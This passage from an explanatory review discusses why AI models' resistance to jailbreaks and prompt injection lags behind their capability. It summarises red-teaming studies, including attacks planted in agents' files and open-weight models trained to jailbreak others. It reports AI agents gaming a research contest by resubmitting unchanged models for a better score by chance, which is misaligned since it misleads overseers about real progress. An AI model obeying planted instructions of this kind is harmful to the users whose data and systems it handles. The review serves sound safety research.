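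Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions, which probably evened out some of the differences between developers. In the Gray Swan results, which Dziemian and colleagues report, attack success rates fell as capability rose among one developer's models, from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Together with Howe and colleagues' results, this suggests that capability helps safety training work but doesn't replace it.

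#### Safety scores that measure capability

Some of the apparent progress in safety may actually be progress in capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then measured the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each of several common safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

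| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

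Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. For comparison, the correlation between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, is also about 0.82. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work and still report better safety scores.

A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something useful, because a model that understands medicine gives fewer accidentally dangerous answers. But the table is a reason to be cautious about Barak's claim that alignment rises with capability. One of Barak's measures is how well a model follows its developer's written rules, and understanding those rules depends partly on capability.

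The jailbreak rows are less conclusive. Panfilov and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues' result as agreeing with theirs, but under the scoring that Ren and colleagues describe, it shows the opposite trend, with the more capable models of 2024 resisting jailbreaks slightly less well. The most likely reason is that the most capable models of that time were not the ones with the most safety training.

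### Average error and worst-case error

The explanation behind FAR.AI's prediction is mathematical. Suppose *L*(*x*) is how badly a model does on an input *x*, and *P*(*x*) is how often that input occurs in training. Training for capability adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average error,

Σ_*x* *P*(*x*) · *L*(*x*).

Security depends on a different quantity, the error on the worst input that an attacker can find:

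max_{*x* ∈ *A*} *L*(*x*),

where *A* is the set of all inputs the attacker could send. An input that almost never occurs in training adds almost nothing to the average, so training has little effect on it, however badly the model does there. The attacker is free to send that input every time.

Image recognition provides a decade of evidence that robustness to attack can lag behind accuracy. In 2013 researchers showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a computer misidentify it. By early 2023 the best ordinary system correctly labelled 91.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, but a leading defence could guarantee the right label for only 54.6% of them if an attacker could make such changes. After ten years of research on robustness, that guaranteed accuracy was still below the 62% that a system called AlexNet had achieved on unaltered pictures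 in 2012.

FAR.AI's researchers found the same weakness in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. They had chosen Go because they expected its programs, which are built to hold up against an opponent, to be unusually hard to exploit.

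If this explanation is right, models should fail much more often when someone is searching for their weaknesses, and they do. Franco's fixed disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8, but an attacker that revised its requests succeeded on more than a tenth of the harmful intents. Cheating on tasks can fit the explanation too, even though nobody is attacking the model. FAR.AI argues that training itself can serve the same role as an attacker. When a model is rewarded by a grader, training searches for outputs that the grader overrates, so the grader has to correctly judge even the worst output that training can find.

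The explanation accounts for why robustness doesn't improve automatically with capability. But developers can also search for bad inputs themselves and train on them, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, so the explanation can't tell us how robust they have made their models.

### Attackers have better models too

Capability tests mostly stay the same while models improve. A mathematics problem doesn't get harder when a model learns to solve it, but attacks can get stronger because attackers can switch to better models.

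Panfilov and colleagues measured how a model's capability affects its success at jailbreaking other models. They trained 22 open-weight models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that the models would not refuse to act as attackers. With each attack method, an attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 forbidden requests. The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because these jailbreaks depend on persuasion.

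For most targets, an attack's success depended on the capability gap between attacker and target. If both improve at the same rate, attacks will keep succeeding about as often, however capable the target becomes. An older model that stays in use becomes easier to break as open-weight attackers catch up with it. DeepMind's results fit this well. A Gemini model that resisted older attackers in most scenarios failed in most of them against Gemini 4 Argon.

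In Howe and colleagues' experiments, attackers also benefited more than defenders from extra computing power. When both sides doubled theirs, attacks succeeded more often at every model size. But the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so the researchers think defenders might win in the long run. Panfilov and colleagues likewise forecast that human attackers will become ineffective against future models, because people's own abilities stay roughly fixed. AISI's experts now need longer to find a jailbreak, which is consistent with that forecast, but people can use AI models to help them attack.

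A successful attack is also more useful to the attacker than it used to be. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

Attackers have improved, which explains why models' resistance to attacks can stall even when developers work on it. This doesn't explain cheating on ordinary tasks, which involves no attacker. It also doesn't explain why some developers' models resist attacks much better than others, because attackers can use the same tools on all of them.

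### The same failure does more harm

Agents have more access than chatbots did, so the same failure can do more damage. INFUSE gives agents 40 realistic jobs, such as fixing software or setting up a system, and a terminal where they can run almost any command. Nguyen and colleagues planted 56 kinds of attack in the files and other material the agents would come across, including an instruction to upload a private login key. With no defence, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average when a language model judged the runs, and 15.4% when fixed checks were used.

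Barak's main concern is that the danger can grow while models become more reliable. Greater access explains how this can happen, but not why failure rates don't fall faster.

Access might also raise the failure rate, since an agent that takes more steps reads more text that an attacker could have written. Nguyen and colleagues found that models that took more steps in ordinary runs were hijacked more often (*r* ≈ 0.50), but that any one model was no more vulnerable on its longer tasks (*r* ≈ 0). The number of steps is therefore probably not what makes those models more vulnerable.

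### Capability is easier to check

Developers can automatically check a model's mathematics and programs, so they quickly learn which training methods work. If safety lags because it lacks such checks, it should improve quickly wherever someone adds them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce each of ten failures in a small open-weight model. The failures all had public benchmarks and included jailbreaks, prompt injection and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result.

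The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one fails to improve, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

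The winning methods improved the models on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But easy, repeated feedback is also what made the agents effective. In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The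 version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%.

A few of the agents also cheated. The researchers caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance.

This success makes the explanation less convincing for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which have had benchmarks for years but no easy way to measure the worst case. A fixed benchmark shows whether a model resists known attacks, and Nasr and colleagues found that this is weak evidence that it will resist new ones. The explanation fits cheating better, because a model is rewarded for a bad program only when the automatic check fails to distinguish it from a good one. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. They worry that alignment will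 therefore improve more slowly than capability.

#### Research that nobody can score

Other safety research has no benchmark. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, point out that many tasks in managing AI risk lack practical feedback from experiments. For example, nobody can yet test which dangers a future model will pose.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured whether models can judge such work. They had safety researchers score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where researchers felt confident and one proposal scored clearly higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, while another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

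Models do much better on experiments with a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computing power each used to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, though the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37.

One would expect this contrast if models learn fastest where results can be scored, but TASTE is weak evidence for it. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so Fable 5's 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Unlike the models, the researchers could talk to each other. A reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The "right" answers are also opinions, and before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53%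 of the time.

That disagreement may matter more than the models' score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other models notice. Developers would then believe that they had made a model safe when they hadn't. A faulty method for improving capability, by contrast, usually produces a bad score. Barak also rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough to finish the alignment work themselves, and expects it to take many rounds of experiments.

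### What safety costs developers

Safety work takes time, money and computing power that a developer could spend on capability, and strict safeguards drive away customers. FAR.AI describes a "robustness tax" in image recognition, where defences against altered pictures reduce accuracy on unaltered ones. One of the best defences of 2022 correctly labelled 84% of unaltered pictures, an accuracy that ordinary systems had reached four years earlier. A company that insisted on using that defence would have had to sell a less accurate product.

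Language models seem to lose less capability when they are made safer, but the loss varies. Chen and colleagues' agents found methods that largely preserved the models' general abilities. On a set of cases picked because attacks often worked, Nguyen and colleagues cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding warnings about injections to their agents' instructions. The warnings made some models noticeably worse at their tasks. System-level defences such as CaMeL can reduce usefulness much more, and strict filters hinder biologists' work.

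No large developer seems to publish what share of its budget goes to safety, so release schedules are better evidence. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, published the system card for GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September, and released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 75 days after that.

Outside testers have to work within those gaps. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. It found that an early version, tested without external classifiers, rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, a problem GPT-6 Astra had not had. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

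This episode can support either side. Three weeks were enough to find and fix a serious regression. But the model had lost a safety behaviour that its predecessor had, and testers have to check for such losses with each release. The schedule doesn't show what they would have found with more time.

Developers also make different choices about releasing similar models, so the technology alone doesn't determine those choices. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as about as capable of carrying out a cyberattack as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly less so. OpenAI released a version to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic kept Mythos from the public.

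### What the differences between developers show

Models of similar capability can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are, which suggests that the lag doesn't come only from the mathematics of worst cases, better attackers or missing benchmarks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. Baig and colleagues describe both models as at the frontier on general tests of agents. The two developers train their models in broadly similar ways, face the same attackers and can use the same published research.

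The gap is also unlikely to come from attackers' preferences for certain models. In the original Gray Swan competition, most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate.

The speed of Gemini's improvement also strongly suggests that developers can control how well their models resist attacks. When the researchers replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google reports that fewer than 1% of the competition's attacks work on recent Gemini models. Resistance can also decline between versions. Early Llama models were unusually resistant, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning, but later, more capable versions lost that resistance.

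However, the difference between companies may not be effort alone. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each spends on resistance to injection, and one may have found a better method. Effort also doesn't always produce resistance. Meta's SecAlign-70B was specially trained against prompt injection, but it was one of the open-weight models in the competition, which were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models.

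A more serious objection is that the gains may not hold against stronger attackers. In DeepMind's study, Gemini 4 Argon never failed against the weaker attackers, but the strongest ones succeeded against it about a third as often as against the three open-weight models, so its advantage over those models was much smaller.

A factor of three is still useful, and few attackers are as well equipped as DeepMind's. The comparison between developers suggests that more work on training could prevent most of the injections that succeed against the weaker commercial models today. DeepMind's main results include no models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they don't show how much of the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and Sol would remain under a stronger attack.
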